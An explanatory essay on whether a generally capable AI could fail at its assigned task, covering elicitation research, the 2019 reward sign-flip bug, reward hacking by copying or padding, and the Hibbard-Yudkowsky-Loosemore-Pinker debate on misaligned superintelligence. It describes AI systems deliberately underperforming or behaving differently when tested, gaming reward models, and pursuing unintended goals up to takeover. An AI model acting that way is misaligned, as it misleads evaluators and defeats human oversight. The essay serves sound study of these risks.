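# Whether a generally intelligent system could be selectively incompetent at its assigned task

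## What would it mean for a capable system to fail at one task?

Selective incompetence is poor performance at one task, or in one domain, by a system that does well at others of similar difficulty. It matters to debates over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the accidents people worry about seem to require it. In these scenarios, a machine that can outwit everyone fails catastrophically at the one job its makers built it to do. Some critics think this combination is so strange that it could arise only if someone designed the machine to fail at that particular job. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "fail" means.

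In a 2013 online debate about AI risk, one participant asked the others to imagine an ordinary, unintelligent program that controls a tennis racket. The program uses Newton's laws to predict the path of an incoming ball, and its programmer wants it to use the prediction to hit the ball back. Instead, the racket dodges every ball. The program predicts the path very well, but a wrong instruction in the code makes it move the racket out of the way. Dodging every ball requires good predictions, because a program with bad physics would move the racket to more or less random places and occasionally hit a ball by luck.

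The word "mistake" can refer to the program's error about the ball or the programmer's error about the program, and the tennis story involves only the programmer's error.

### Four reasons for a missed ball

In the original story, the program has the ability and uses it fully, but for something other than what the programmer wanted. If the program were slightly different, the same poor score could have other causes. If the balls are light and the programmer left air resistance out of the equations, the program lacks the ability, because no part of it can compute the ball's true path under any setting. If the physics is right but slow, and the program uses a crude guess unless the user switches on a careful mode, the program has the ability but doesn't show it by default. Or the programmer might have added a rule that makes the racket miss whenever an examiner is watching, in which case the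 rule would suppress an ability the program would otherwise show.

Someone has to write that last rule for a tennis program. A system that can plan can also fail the way a pool hustler does, by losing on purpose because it expects to gain from looking weak. Holding back overlaps with pursuing a different aim, since the hustler also has an aim other than winning this game. But a system that is only pursuing a different aim shows its skill openly in doing so. One that holds back is trying to score low, so its performance should change with who is watching or what depends on the result.

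The first step is to check whether there is a failure to explain. A single wrong answer proves very little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because the model may have erred by chance, the question may be ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread a correct answer. The paper looks for weaknesses only in groups of test items that share the same conditions, and it counts a pattern as a capability only if it holds steady across such a group. For the racket, a group would be a few hundred balls at similar speeds and angles.

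*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a formula for much the same thought. Give a model $M$ many queries $q$, phrase each with many prompts $p$, and score every answer with a measure $m$. The capability is present if the average score stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(M;q,p)\right] \geq \tau,$$

and if small changes of wording leave that result standing. A lot hangs on which prompts go into the average. A model may fail under ordinary prompts and succeed under better ones, or succeed when researchers steer it by adjusting its internal activity. The paper's word for such a capability is "latent"; "absent" covers whatever takes explicit training to acquire. For questions of safety a slightly wider notion is more useful, on which a system's capability is whatever it can do under the best prompting or after light further training, whether or not it does it by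 default. The reason for letting in a little training is that a small set of examples can bring out a difficult skill but can hardly teach one from nothing. Elicitation is the name for prompting or training of this sort.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measures how often models fail to recall facts they have stored (lost keys), as opposed to facts they never stored (empty shelves). To test storage of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, it gave a model each article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had the model supply what came next. To test recall, it asked about the fact without that context, in two wordings and in both directions. Direction matters because a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The strongest of the 13 models tested,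 including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% when they had to answer straight away. When models could write out intermediate steps first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded once on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The researchers chose this standard because they held that real knowledge should survive a change of phrasing. Even so, on an ordinary test all these misses would have looked like ignorance. More data or a bigger model can remedy ignorance, but poor access calls instead for changes in later training or more room to reason. The method also assumes that the model answers as well as it can, so a fact that the model withheld under every prompt would be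 counted as not stored.

Detecting a different aim requires another kind of test. An examiner could have the ball program print its forecast, which would show that its physics is sound, and then look at what the racket's movements achieve, since consistent, skilful dodging is hard to explain as a lack of ability. To detect an ability that a system is holding back, the examiner has to vary whatever would give it a reason to hold back, such as whether the situation looks like a test. The examiner could also train the system briefly on correct answers and see whether its score rises faster than learning could explain.

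### How a language model comes by its skills

Someone can find the faulty line in the ball program's code, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such line. It is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which its makers set by training. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each guess an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) says that models gain broad knowledge of the world and some reasoning skill this way, but that their behaviour is hard to control with precision, because this stage involves no guidance on how to behave. Models reason far better now than they did in 2023, but pretraining still offers no such guidance.

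The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to users' requests. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a sum by checking it. For matters of taste, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Engineers choose the texts, the examples and the scoring, and training finds some setting of the numbers that does well by those choices, without anyone writing the skills or goals line by line.

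An accident in an early use of this method comes close to being the ball program in real life. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers wanted a model that would continue snippets from books in a "positive and happy" way. Training pushed up the reward model's score, while a penalty kept the text close to what the original model would have written, so that it stayed readable. If such training runs to its ideal end, the probability that the model continues a prompt $x$ with the text $y$ is

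$$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability under the original model, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the penalty holds. The command of English sits in $\rho$. The score $r$ decides which of the many fluent continuations the model favours.

Then a rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to maximise $-r$ instead of $r$ while still being pulled towards natural English. The people rating the samples had been told to mark sexually explicit passages very low, so the model quickly learned to write only such passages, however innocent the opening. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after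 it had finished.

Nobody designed that model to fail, and its English remained intact. But the failure was total, and anyone who read a page of the output would have noticed it. A fault that appeared only in rare situations would be much harder to catch.

A reward model's preferences can also invert without a bug in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a state-of-the-art reward model on 1,000 harmful comparisons from one domain, and its preferences inverted in seven other domains. The inversion was more complete than the one the same data caused in the language model that the reward model was built from. Because the data was harmful by design, the experiment shows how little data can cause an inversion, but not how often one would happen by accident.

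### Intention, instruction, training objective, learned goal

A mismatch between what people want from a trained system and what they get can arise in several places. The assigned task is the job as the system's makers or users intend it. They put some of that intention into a written instruction. The training objective is the score that training raises, which may or may not track the task or the instruction. The learned goal is what the finished system's behaviour in fact aims at.

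One case from the 2019 experiments shows all of these. The researchers wanted their model to write good summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They told the labellers, paid workers who compared samples, to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but did not tell them to penalise copying. The training objective was the reward model's estimate of what labellers would pick. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on the posts and 84% on the news. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* attributes this to a mismatch between the quality the researchers had in mind and what labellers checked, since labellers can work fast by looking mainly for copying.

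The objective was only part of the cause, though, because the system also could not yet paraphrase reliably. Models that paraphrased more made more errors. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind by hand, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the posts and 29 of the news articles, against 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Copying avoided many of these errors, and the score rewarded it. Real failures can easily mix causes like these, which the tennis program keeps separate.

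*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) later measured the gap between score and intention directly. It tested surface features of answers, for instance by adding redundant phrases to a concise reply without otherwise changing its content. On average, such features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and at −0.12 with those of people, so the models tended to give higher scores to features that people, if anything, mildly disliked. A language model that learns to pad its answers because such a reward model scores them higher is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

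The computer running the ball program executes each line of code as written, whatever the programmer meant. Instructions to a language model are in English and are not executed this way. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a long "constitution" for its general-access models and uses it in training. The document can shape behaviour only through its effect on training or as text the model reads, and what the model learns from it may differ from what Anthropic meant.

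The essay *AIs as Modern Genies* traces the trouble in old tales of wishing to the gap "between wishes as stated and wishes as intended". A listener with good judgement can often close that gap. Trained systems have a second gap, between understanding a request and being disposed to carry it out. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* says bluntly that minds which people grow "don't care about what you ask them to care about". That is a forecast of what happens by default, and experiments have to settle how far it holds. A learned goal may also match the intended one throughout training and diverge only in a new situation, where the system keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

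### Must selective failure be designed, and can it be?

Selective failure raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it must be designed, or whether a system of great general ability could also botch its assigned task by accident. The second is whether it can be designed. Developers might have good reason to want a model that knows a lot of biology and is useless for making weapons, but it is not obvious that they could remove or suppress one ability, or plant one false belief, without impairing the rest of the model.

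When a system fails because it lacks an ability, whether that gap could arise by accident or be made on purpose depends on how separable abilities are. Both are possible if abilities are compartmentalised, so that one can change alone, but a narrow gap is unlikely to arise by chance and hard to produce deliberately if abilities are entangled, so that changing one changes others. Failure caused by a wrong aim does not depend on separability in the same way. The tennis program had no gap in its physics, and the model that wrote obscene fiction had no gap in its English. Evidence that abilities are entangled would therefore count against accidental gaps in what a system can do, but would not settle what the system uses its abilities for.

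## Why have critics said that selective failure would need deliberate design?

In most of the scenarios these critics attack, a machine has a benevolent goal, such as making humans happy, but pursues it in an obviously wrong way. The critics reply that a machine that understood its goal so poorly could never have become so capable. Some also object that its builders would have to be brilliant at every part of the job except the most important one.

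### A galaxy full of smiley faces

The dispute goes back to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which his critic Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard wanted engineers to start with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then permanently wire the result into a more complex machine so that human happiness would act as its reward. Yudkowsky, a founding member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that the recogniser might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than any person) with that recogniser inside it might then fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

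In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions behind this story contradictory because the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish" a smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference. In an email of 5 June 2006, he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions more accurately than people do.

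In a second email two days later, Hibbard gave the clearest early description of selective incompetence. He asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky had told an often-repeated story about an army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to spot cloudy days instead. Hibbard considered that a plain failure of intelligence, and thought a machine that failed that way would threaten nobody. He argued that the smiley story required "general success at intelligence" combined with an "absurd failure of intelligence" in the one part that recognises humans and their emotions.

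Yudkowsky answered that the machine would see the difference between a smiley and a face, since the two images are different strings of ones and zeros, but he worried about how it would classify them. If the training examples contrast smiling people with dogs, cats and boats, they don't determine which group a smiley belongs to. Hibbard replied that humans constantly rely on one another to classify things the same way, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus too, and that nobody disputes that a molecular smiley is not a human.

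But Hibbard said the mind would learn to sort as humans do if its training rewarded agreement with humans, and his 2001 design doesn't meet that condition. In that design, the engineers finish the recogniser and freeze it before the machine around it becomes intelligent, so it isn't contradictory for the recogniser to stay crude while the rest improves. By 2004 Hibbard had moved to a design that keeps learning what people and their happiness look like, with people's agreement as the reward for that learning. He told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that happening. His objection is therefore much stronger when applied to the later design than to the one Yudkowsky had criticised.

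### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned Hibbard's complaint into a general theory of where such stories go wrong. The nanny comes from a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, who imagined an all-powerful computer that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In MIRI's variant, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observed that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet we are supposed to go on calling an AI superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

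He argued that the storytellers had one kind of machine in mind, which he named "Canonical Logical AI". It stores knowledge as symbols with clear meanings, combines them into statements, and derives new statements by rules. A separate component holds the goals, also written as statements, and a function that scores how desirable every possible state of the world is. The machine then does whatever it predicts will lead to the highest score.

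Loosemore thought people also tacitly assumed that this machine follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Once it has reached a conclusion, no context, contrary evidence or protest from its builders can make it suspect an error in its reasoning. It may conclude that something is only 70% likely, but it can't doubt the reasoning that produced that estimate.

Loosemore argued that the doctrine contradicts what any such machine would know about itself. It would know that many of its concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that engineers keep revising its reasoning software, sometimes with unexpected effects. It would also know that it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop. Loosemore didn't believe that a coherent intelligence could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question.

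Loosemore imagined the programmers reminding the nanny that its reasoning can fail, telling it that a design error which sets it against their intentions is a perfect example, and asking it to drop the dopamine plan. The story works only if the nanny answers "I don't care". As evidence that people do assume the doctrine, he cited the "Golem Genie" of Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, an imaginary being with immense power that follows precise instructions to the letter.

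Loosemore's argument is a good one for mistakes about facts. A machine that could never revise a bad inference would make errors in everything it did, and would be unlikely to conquer anyone. But his argument depends mostly on treating a goal that the makers did not intend as the same sort of mistake. Rob Bensinger had already rejected that step in 2013, arguing that a machine could know what its makers meant and not care.

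### Would a check have saved the nanny?

Loosemore also suggested a practical remedy, in which programmers add code that compares the machine's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but worried that a machine with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction might find that the most thorough way to do so was to rewire their brains.

Loosemore found this absurd because a machine that must check with its programmers before it acts would have to check the brain-rewiring plan too, and they would say no. It could skip the check only if its design ranked efficiency above checking, which nothing requires. In the longer version of *The Maverick Nanny*, published in July 2014, Loosemore concluded that Yudkowsky had "designed the machine to fail". He was criticizing Yudkowsky as the author of a thought experiment, not a future engineer, but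 the phrase comes close to the idea that selective failure must be designed deliberately.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have had different mechanisms in mind. The programmers' satisfaction is an outcome, which a machine can bring about by illegitimate means, while a duty to ask first restricts the order in which it does things. Loosemore is right that such a duty would block the brain-rewiring plot. But somebody still has to write code that determines what counts as an action and what counts as an honest description of a plan, and Yudkowsky's remaining point was that people can get that code wrong too. In the 2013 debate, Loosemore answered a similar worry by saying that the check is part of the machine's goal rather than an external guard it could get round, so the machine would be as motivated to check as to do anything else. If builders can achieve that, which the other side doubts,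 the nanny scenario fails.

### Minds that settle

Loosemore's deeper remedy was a different kind of mind, which he called a "swarm relaxation intelligence". It consists of many small elements, often with no clear meaning individually, that are linked by weak constraints. The elements keep adjusting until the whole system settles into a state that satisfies most of the constraints reasonably well. People read a smudged word in roughly this way, combining clues from the visible letters, the grammar and the subject without relying on any single one. Goals would work the same way, so a plan to put everyone in jars would conflict with thousands of facts about people stored in the system, and no single line of code could override them all.

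In support, he argued that nobody had built a human-level mind of the logical type, so there was no evidence about how one would "inevitably" behave, while there were about seven billion minds of the other type, all human. He also predicted that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm system.

The number of existing examples weakens confident claims about what logical machines must do. It is less reassuring about swarm systems, since all seven billion examples are humans who got their motives from evolution and upbringing, and some of them have committed atrocities with their general intelligence intact. Another problem is that Loosemore's forecast of self-repair assumes the machine would want the repair he has in mind.

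Today's language models have no goals written into them as explicit statements, so they are much closer to Loosemore's second design than to his first. Yet the flipped sign that produced the obscene text in 2019 affected a network of this kind. The error was in the training procedure, outside the network itself, so the network's rich sense of context gave no protection. But that model was far too weak to notice that anything was wrong, and Loosemore's claim is about minds that could.

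### Builders who get everything right except the goal

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who took part in the same 2013 debate, emphasized the role of the people who build the machine. He first compared how ordinary software fails with how general AI fails in disaster stories. When ordinary software fails, it generally stops working properly. It crashes or freezes, and a self-driving car stops in a safe mode or hits something. The imagined AI has the wrong purpose but still excels at improving itself and at deceiving and defeating people. It also always breaks out of its limits, while ordinary software stays within the time and memory its programmers allow. Kruel asked why a general AI would fail so differently.

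Another participant partly answered this by pointing out that plenty of software runs normally but gives wrong results, such as a spreadsheet with a small arithmetic error far down in the decimals. But Kruel was asking about a system that fails this way and can still outwit people, which a faulty spreadsheet doesn't do.

Kruel's best-known argument in the thread was that each generation of software is better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean, and that the next few generations will continue the trend. Yet if the stories are right, a later generation will be superhumanly good at understanding what people mean and catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing it. Kruel asked what would have happened in between. Companies have good reason to keep the trend going. Apple, for example, wants its voice assistant Siri to grasp what customers expect without their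 having to program anything. Kruel imagined a robot that attends classes and perhaps steps on someone's toes, which its makers then have to fix. He found it absurd that such a robot might take "earn a college degree" to mean killing everyone else and printing a certificate.

One opponent cited phone autocorrect, which can turn an innocent word into an obscene one. Kruel accepted the example but used it against the opponent. He argued that a machine that made such slips could never overpower humanity, because that would take a long run of correct solutions to hard problems. If its builders had managed to eliminate the slips, he asked, how did they "selectively fail" when they set its goal? How unlikely such a failure would be depends on whether the machine's skills and its goal come from the same work.

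Kruel also argued, more abstractly, that an AI would threaten humanity's existence only if it were better than people at preventing errors. To build one, people would first have to become dramatically better at catching errors themselves, and people that careful wouldn't make the fatal mistake. This version is weaker. Critics in the thread replied that an asteroid can kill everyone without preventing any errors, and that people already make tools that are better than they are at catching particular kinds of error. The second reply is the stronger one because it shows that a machine can be more careful than its builders, as when a chess program finds blunders that its programmers would miss.

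The trend argument holds up better, and half of it has come true, since current language models interpret everyday requests far better than Siri did in 2013. But "understanding and doing what people mean" combines two abilities that companies have a commercial reason to keep together, and the dispute is about the "doing". The argument also requires progress to be gradual enough for people to notice and fix each failure. Kruel acknowledged this. His opponents expected a "seed AI", a modest program that very quickly rewrites itself into a superintelligence, and he said he would fully agree with them about the risk if he accepted that assumption. He instead expected that early versions would not be intelligent enough to hide their plans, and that dangerous tendencies would disrupt a system's ordinary work long before it could overpower anyone.

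### Brilliant and imbecilic

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the argument to a much wider audience in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which he adapted Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He called the scenarios "self-refuting" because they require humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains but wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In Pinker's view, the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an add-on that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence". He said the same of interpreting a speaker's intentions in context, and wrote that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting out the bulb only in a television comedy. He also called a machine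 that pursued paper clips and was oblivious to everything else "artificially stupid", in a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces.

The boldest version of this argument relies on a definition. If intelligence includes reading people's intentions, a superintelligence that misreads them is a contradiction. But the definition doesn't limit what engineers might build. A machine that failed to meet it could still be extraordinarily good at chemistry and strategy.

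Pinker's own account of the mind makes a selectively incompetent machine easier to imagine. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", separate modules with knowledge for separate domains, and ridicules the idea of one elixir that solves every problem. A mind built this way could be superb at chemistry and poor at conversation. He also insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which makes it harder to infer good aims from great ability.

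Much of the critics' argument depends on machines being tested before they are given control. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), put more stress on the safety culture of advanced societies. Governments and engineers have learned from accident statistics, and deaths in industry, homes and transport have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. He thinks it fanciful that the same societies would suddenly give untested machines total control of the physical world.

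The record is impressive, but it comes from accidents that left people alive to assess the harm and change the rules. It is weaker evidence about a machine whose first serious failure might be irreversible, or one that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Some of Pinker's supporting claims are also out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build a general AI and described existing systems as idiot savants. Several large companies now openly pursue general AI, and a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

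### The argument in steps

The critics' combined case, summarized below, is stronger than the case any of them made alone. It applies to an AI whose makers sincerely want it to help people.

1. An AI could overpower humanity only if it understood the world, people included, extremely well. All four critics rely on this. Loosemore had argued before 2014 that an AI confused enough to misread "maximise human pleasure" would never have become powerful in the first place.
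2. An AI with that much understanding would know what its makers meant. Hibbard supplies this for the sorting of things into kinds, and Pinker for the meaning of instructions.
3. If it knew what they meant, and knew that its own reasoning and design could be faulty, it would drop a plan that plainly conflicted with their intentions. This is Loosemore's premise.
4. Software gets better at understanding people and at doing what they mean through the same gradual work, so builders who succeed at the first will very probably succeed at the second. This comes from Kruel.
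5. Builders test a system before they give it power, and a gross fault would show while they could still fix it. Pinker stresses the testing, and Kruel adds that an early system would be too weak to hide the fault.
6. Therefore a powerful AI that was catastrophically bad at its assigned task, and good at nearly everything else, would almost certainly not arise by accident. If one appeared, the likeliest explanation would be that someone had designed it to fail there.

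Many people who fear AI readily grant that a superintelligence would understand its makers. To conclude that it would also do what they meant, critics need a further premise. Loosemore relies on the demand for consistency, and Kruel relies on the habits of engineering. Either premise could fail without the other. An AI might be perfectly consistent in pursuing a goal nobody intended, or engineering might stop being gradual. Testing is meant to catch failures that neither prevents.

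The critics also differ in how much they claim. Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker all say that the scenarios contradict themselves, which a single coherent example is enough to refute, even one as small as the ball-dodging tennis program. Kruel says only that such a combination of competence and incompetence is very unlikely in a machine that can take over the world. His claim is the hardest to dismiss because a toy example is weak evidence against it.

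### Dangers the critics accept

None of this implies that AI is safe, or that intelligence makes a machine kind. Loosemore said that the critics only have to point to the inconsistency and need not mention human values. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016), the computer scientist Alan Bundy argued that machines that are too dumb threaten individual people, though not humanity as a whole. Pinker conceded, in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), that one can imagine a malevolent human who designs and releases a battalion of robots.

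Kruel thought AI would very likely lead to catastrophic events, and that people might be able to cause extinction with systems much less capable than a superintelligence. He considered general AI so dangerous in the hands of unfriendly humans that only a friendly AI that took over the world could ultimately prevent a catastrophe. He rejected only the scenario he called the "dumb superintelligence", in which an AI stupidly misreads its task but is brilliant enough to defeat everyone while carrying it out. In the disasters he expected from misuse, the AI would be very good at the task its unfriendly users assigned it.

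## Is pursuing the wrong goal a kind of incompetence?

The main reply to the critics is that the machine in these stories achieves, with great skill, a goal that nobody meant it to have. The nanny that puts everyone on a dopamine drip fails at its assigned task of making people's lives go well. But if its behaviour aims at a certain chemical state in human brains, it succeeds very well. Similarly, a double agent fails the service that employs him, but nobody would infer from this that he is bad at spying.

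This reply works only if a system can know exactly what people wanted without that knowledge changing what it aims at. Two essays, written six years apart, contain most of the argument that this is possible.

### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that rewinds events unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner sets it to accept only heads and then tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The owner can also grade outcomes by giving each its own chance of a rewind. If heads brings a rewind 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin lands tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, if an outcome $o$ would ordinarily have probability $p(o)$, and its chance of a rewind is $r(o)$, the pump delivers it with probability

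$$P(o) \propto p(o)\,(1 - r(o)).$$

This formula, like the one for the language model whose reward changed sign, multiplies an ordinary probability by a weight, and no term in it represents what the owner intended.

In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so he shows it her photograph and makes a rewind less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button and rewinds almost every future in which he presses it, but a burning beam kills him as he reaches for the button.

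If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because he wants much more than distance. He wants her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and he would sacrifice the family dog for that but probably not a stranger. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He accepted that a person's judgements are finite, so a program of finite length could reproduce them all, but he didn't expect the program to be short.

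The story has an obvious weakness as an answer to the critics, because the pump understands nothing and gets its power by magic, whereas the critics hold that real power over people requires understanding them. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that its point was how much information such a machine's goals must contain. The confusion is understandable, since the essay sorts genies partly by intelligence and so invites comparison with AI. Still, the narrower point is compatible with everything the critics say about comprehension. It shows that a wish is very long if someone has to write it out in full, but doesn't explain why a listener who already understood the wish couldn't fill in the rest.

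### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger took up this question in his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", whose title became a slogan for the whole reply to the critics. It opens with a parody of their argument, in which a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and the result is a heap of ashes. The man concludes that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help him, and nobody built it to hate him.

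He has overlooked the possibility that the machine understood him but that this understanding served none of its aims. In this debate, "caring" is shorthand for what a system's behaviour aims at, and need not involve any feeling.

Bensinger argued against the natural suggestion of telling the machine to do what people mean and waiting for it to become clever enough to work that out. In his account, programmers write the goals of the seed AI when neither they nor the seed understands human values well. The superintelligence that grows out of it does understand those values, but too late to help write the goals, and it acts on the ones it started with.

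If the programmers instruct the machine to adopt better goals as soon as it can tell which goals are better, they also have to define "better" in the seed, as a test that new goals must pass. If that test is slightly wrong, the mature machine will expertly choose goals that pass it.

Bensinger granted that a seed AI that aimed at its programmers' intentions would be safe. He counted this as a solution to the problem, not as evidence that the problem was easy. That is fair, but pointing a machine to a morality it has already learned might be a much smaller job than writing out a whole morality. A critic can accept all of Yudkowsky's essay and still hope that the pointing is easy. Bensinger doubted it, partly because "meaning" might turn out to be thousands of unrelated problems and partly because even a machine told to obey has to care about what speakers leave unsaid.

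### Mistaken by whose standard?

In the discussion that followed, Bensinger distinguished false beliefs from unwanted goals. A machine with a false belief about a ball's path has a reason to correct it, whatever it wants to do with the ball. A goal contains no predictions, so no observation can prove it false. If a machine's final goal were to produce exactly what a present-day autocorrect produces, including the obscene mistakes, it would have no reason to improve the program, because better output would not meet that goal.

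*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026) draws a milder version of this distinction for current systems. It separates "genie behavior", where the problem is how a system interprets or achieves a request, from outright failure, such as giving second-quarter figures to someone who asked for third-quarter ones.

Loosemore objected to the idea of a machine that is incoherent in only one place, one that sees no contradiction between making people happy and overriding their protests, yet plots without error. He said his opponents had misread him as arguing that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to be dangerous.

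One reader of Loosemore's paper replied that the machine may not be contradicting itself. If its goal is to make human brains match a sample of brain chemistry, it can believe everything people tell it about true happiness, because none of that is relevant to brain chemistry. The reader suggested that Loosemore's "logical infallibility" was really goal infallibility, since the machine could accept that any of its conclusions might be wrong and still have no way to think its goal mistaken.

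Whether there is a contradiction depends on how the machine's goal is specified. The goal could be a definition with every detail fixed in advance, or it could be closer to the bare word "happiness", with the machine filling in the details as it learns more and asks people. In the second case, both better understanding and the protests can change what the goal recommends. Much of the quarrel seems to come from one side picturing the first kind of goal and the other side the second. Another participant suggested, as a rough test, that there is little risk if the same software both interprets human values and chooses plans, but that if separate software does each job, the plans may not match the interpreted values. High intelligence doesn't determine which of these designs a machine has.

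### Why care about truth and not about meaning?

Kruel also replied that a dangerous machine would have to care about many things to work at all, including accurate beliefs, good plans and not getting caught. He asked why it should be any harder to make it care about what people mean.

The usual answer distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues to achieve something else. Accurate beliefs help with almost any final goal, so a capable planner will seek them even if truth isn't one of its final goals. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers whether a smart machine without curiosity would add the emotion to itself. It would have good reason to if it would otherwise have no interest in learning, but a machine can also investigate things because it expects the answers to be useful.

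Understanding what people mean is useful in the same way, so a capable machine would probably learn that too. But doing what they mean helps a machine with an unrelated goal only as long as people can reward it, correct it or switch it off.

That answers the question as Kruel put it, but only for a machine that already reasons from a final goal to the means. A system in training doesn't start out that way, so training has to produce its accuracy as well as its aims. Its false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, which happens whether or not anyone is watching. But its aims are corrected by people or programs that score its behaviour, and those scores can be wrong, as they were when the labellers favoured summaries copied from the source.

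### Goals that nobody wrote

Critics also object that Bensinger's argument assumes a hand-written utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Language models have no such formula, and they learn many human concepts in pretraining, before developers train them to behave in particular ways.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues, against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that current systems have to learn very early what people mean by words such as "helpfulness" and "honesty", though it accepts that a system could know this and not be motivated by it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to the older picture of superintelligence, arguing that we can't simply assume such a machine would understand morality or instructions so poorly that people would have to give it goals in a crude form.

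This greatly weakens the argument from timing. If a model understands "honest" before anyone tries to make it honest, developers can use that understanding, for instance by having a model judge answers against written principles and training on its judgements. In 2013 Bensinger thought that asking the machine for help with its own goals was circular, because a machine clever enough to help would already have its goals. Language models can provide some of that help before their goals are fixed.

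The distinction between knowing and caring still holds, however. Pretraining text includes both honest letters and fraudulent ones. A model that predicts both well has to represent honesty in some detail, but the task doesn't train it to prefer honesty to fraud. Later training has to supply that preference, and may supply one slightly different from what the developers intended. None of this requires a hand-written utility function, and the model that produced obscene fiction in 2019 didn't have one.

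### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing twice?

The general claim behind the reply is the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's 2012 claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a position on one of two perpendicular axes doesn't fix the position on the other. The "almost" allows for possible exceptions, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent. Bostrom's usual example is a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

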